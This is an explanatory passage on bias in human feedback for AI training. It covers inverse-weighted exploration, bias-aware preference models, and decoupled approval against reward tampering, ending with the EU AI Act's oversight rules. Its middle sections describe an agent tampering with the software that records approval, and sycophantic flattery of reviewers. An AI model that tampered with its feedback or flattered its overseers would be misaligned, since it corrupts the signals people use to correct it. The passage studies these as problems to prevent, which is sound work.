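If the hospital biopsies only patients the tool marks "abnormal", it also needs to follow up a random sample of those marked "normal" to find the cancers the tool missed. Doctors wouldn't biopsy healthy people just to collect data, so the follow-up would have to be something safer, such as another scan. If a recommendation leads to treatment, the hospital also has to record the treatment, or it will mistake successful prevention for a false alarm.

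### Recording whether anyone looked

A developer could also keep the acceptances but give less weight to those that show no sign of thought. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners about agents' permission requests, and one said they often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". If a system learned permission rules from this person's approvals, the rules would partly reflect time pressure.

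*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends collecting evidence that people actually review the proposals they approve. This evidence includes how long they take, how often they edit or reject proposals, whether the screen shows them the consequences, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. The paper also recommends planting proposals that contain a serious error, with software that blocks the action if someone approves it. These directly measure how often reviewers catch errors. Planting sound proposals as well would measure how often reviewers wrongly override sound ones.

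Time alone is a poor measure of how carefully someone reviewed a suggestion. An expert may recognise a correct answer in two seconds, and someone else may leave the window open while doing something else. The students who gave reasons but accepted all eight suggestions took a median of about two minutes, as long as the more selective students who didn't have to write anything. Discarding every quick acceptance would also skew the training data towards hard cases, because people rightly accept easy ones faster. Some reviewers will also wait before they click once they know that the software times them.

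### Giving hidden options a chance

Better judgements don't help with an option that nobody sees. Random exploration means occasionally showing an option that the system would otherwise have left out. Suppose an online shop that normally recommends item A shows item B on a random 5% of 1,000 visits, and people accept B 30 times. The shop would expect to show B about 50 times, so its estimated acceptance rate is

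30 / (0.05 × 1,000) = 60%.

Inverse weighting counts each acceptance of B as 1/0.05 = 20 acceptances, because the shop showed B on only one visit in 20. Survey statisticians have long used the same technique to correct for groups they sampled too little.

Because the chance was a constant 5%, the shop could have done without weights and divided the acceptances by the number of times it showed B. The weights matter when the system shows an item more often to people who are likely to accept it. In the next example, half of 1,000 shoppers are fans of an item and the shop has learned to show it mainly to them.

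| | Fans | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would accept the item if they saw it | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that the shop shows it | 50% | 5% | |
| Times shown | 250 | 25 | 275 |
| Acceptances | 200 | 5 | 205 |
| Acceptances divided by the chance | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The raw acceptance rate is 205 out of 275, or about 75%. The weighted estimate is 500 out of 1,000, which matches the true rate of 50% for all shoppers.

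Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) tested the method in *Recommendations as Treatments*, using ratings of songs and coats. People had chosen some of the items they rated, and others were assigned at random. Models trained on ratings of the chosen items predicted ratings of the randomly assigned items more accurately when the researchers weighted the training data this way.

Weighting can't recover anything about an option the system never shows, because its chance of being shown is zero. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, since a single acceptance of an item shown on one visit in 1,000 counts as 1,000 acceptances. Developers often cap the weights to prevent this, which brings back some of the original bias. They also need to know the chance that a person saw the item, which is lower than the chance that it appeared on the page. The weights correct only for exposure, so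 if a shopper accepts B out of habit, that counts as 20 habitual acceptances.

Exploration loses the shop acceptances whenever the random item is worse than the usual one. If people would accept B only 30% of the time and A 50% of the time, showing B 50 times loses about 10 acceptances. If people would instead accept B 60% of the time, 50 showings would be too few to distinguish it reliably from an item with a 50% rate, because the standard error would be about 7 points. The shop would need roughly 200 showings, or 4,000 visits.

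Random recommendations do little harm in a shop, but a hospital can't show doctors random diagnoses, and a coding agent shouldn't try random commands on a company's database. Both can still randomise which harmless options they show, or whether they show a recommendation at all.

### Slower signals and corrected ones

A developer can also base the reward on later outcomes. Cursor already checks whether an edit stays in the code, and other systems could check whether a patient recovers or whether a user is still satisfied a month later. Waiting gives people time to discover mistakes, but a faulty edit is more likely to stay in the code as people check less.

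Slow signals also conflict with the need for fresh data. Cursor can release a new version of its agent every five hours, so feedback that takes a month to arrive may apply to a version more than a hundred releases old. Slow signals are also harder to trace to a particular edit. If a program crashes, someone has to work out which of several thousand accepted edits caused it.

Another approach keeps the quick feedback but allows for bias in it. A more general form of the Bradley-Terry formula includes a number β for how reliably people choose the answer they value more:

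probability that people prefer A = σ(β(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

When β is near zero, a choice contains almost no information about which answer is better. But setting one low β for the whole dataset doesn't correct a shared bias. If three in four people choose the flattering answer, its best-fitting score is higher than the other answer's by log(3)/β, which is positive for any positive β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β from case to case, so that training relies less on choices that bias probably influenced.

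In one test, three of the four responses to each question were biased. The method reached 67.6% accuracy on one dataset and 49.2% on another, while versions with a fixed β stayed below about 2% on the first and 10% on the second. However, the datasets contained known kinds of bias. If a reviewer accepts a correct answer without reading it, the answer's wording doesn't show this, so the method would need some other clue.

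### Penalties for changing people

A developer can also subtract reward when the system shifts people's preferences. This worked in a simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, though it reduced engagement somewhat. To apply it to real people, a platform would have to estimate how their tastes would have developed without its influence. The platform could get a baseline by showing random recommendations to a randomly chosen group of users for months, but those users would get a worse service.

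The developer also has to decide before training which of a person's preferences the penalty should protect, and no experiment can settle that choice.

### Separating approval from the action

A penalty requires the developer to know which influence to look for. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove the incentive to tamper with approval without having to detect the tampering. Normally an agent acts and a supervisor approves or disapproves of that action, so an action that distorts the approval can raise its own reward. With decoupled approval, the agent independently picks two actions in the same situation, then carries out one while the supervisor judges the other.

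Suppose an agent is equally likely to do its work or to tamper with the software that records approval. An honest supervisor would give work 1 point and tampering 0. Once the agent has tampered, the software adds 2 points to whatever the supervisor enters.

| Action that training updates | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 |
| Tamper | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 |

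Under ordinary approval, tampering earns more points than work, so training makes tampering more common. Under decoupled approval, the agent still tampers half the time at first, but the extra points from tampering go equally to both judged actions. Work therefore stays one point ahead, and training makes work more common.

The general argument uses the policy gradient formula from earlier. Let *a* be the action the agent carries out, *b* the action the supervisor judges, and *c*(*a*) the distortion that *a* causes. Because the agent picks *a* and *b* independently, the distortion's average effect on training is

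E[ *c*(*a*) × ∇ log π(*b* | *s*) ] = E[ *c*(*a*) ] × E[ ∇ log π(*b* | *s*) ] = 0.

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total amount.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where the agent's feedback passed through objects that the agent could disturb. Agents trained with standard methods tampered with the feedback, whereas agents trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task.

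Decoupled approval protects the supervisor's feedback from distortion by the action the agent carries out, but not by the action the supervisor judges. People have to read a reply to judge it, and a flattering reply influences them as they read. Decoupled approval would therefore not have prevented the sycophancy in ChatGPT's 2025 update if the judged replies were themselves flattering. It would be more useful for an agent whose earlier actions could change the evidence on the supervisor's screen.

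Asking the supervisor to approve one command while the agent runs another also makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to predict whether an action would have been good without seeing its results. A company can't use the same click as permission for the agent to act, so a person who wants control over a software agent would need to answer two requests, one to authorise the next step and one to train the model.

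### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules on automation bias and feedback loops for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices and many systems for hiring, education and credit scoring. Most shopping recommenders, general chatbots and coding agents fall outside that class.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The article treats this tendency as a particular concern for systems that make recommendations for human decisions.

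Awareness is a weak requirement, since flawed advice lowered scores even among the physicians in Pakistan who were trained to use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible mitigation, but notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require planted errors or blind samples, though a provider could use them to show that oversight works.

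For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a watchlist, the article generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is closer to a real second judgement, but both people may anchor on the system's match if they see it before judging for themselves. In the flight experiments, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone.

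Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loop, but they can choose which measures to use.

Its wording fits a model that updates itself in use better than it fits a locked scan tool whose maker trains a replacement on a year of clinicians' answers. Article 10, on training data, partly fills that gap by requiring providers to examine their data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

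The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
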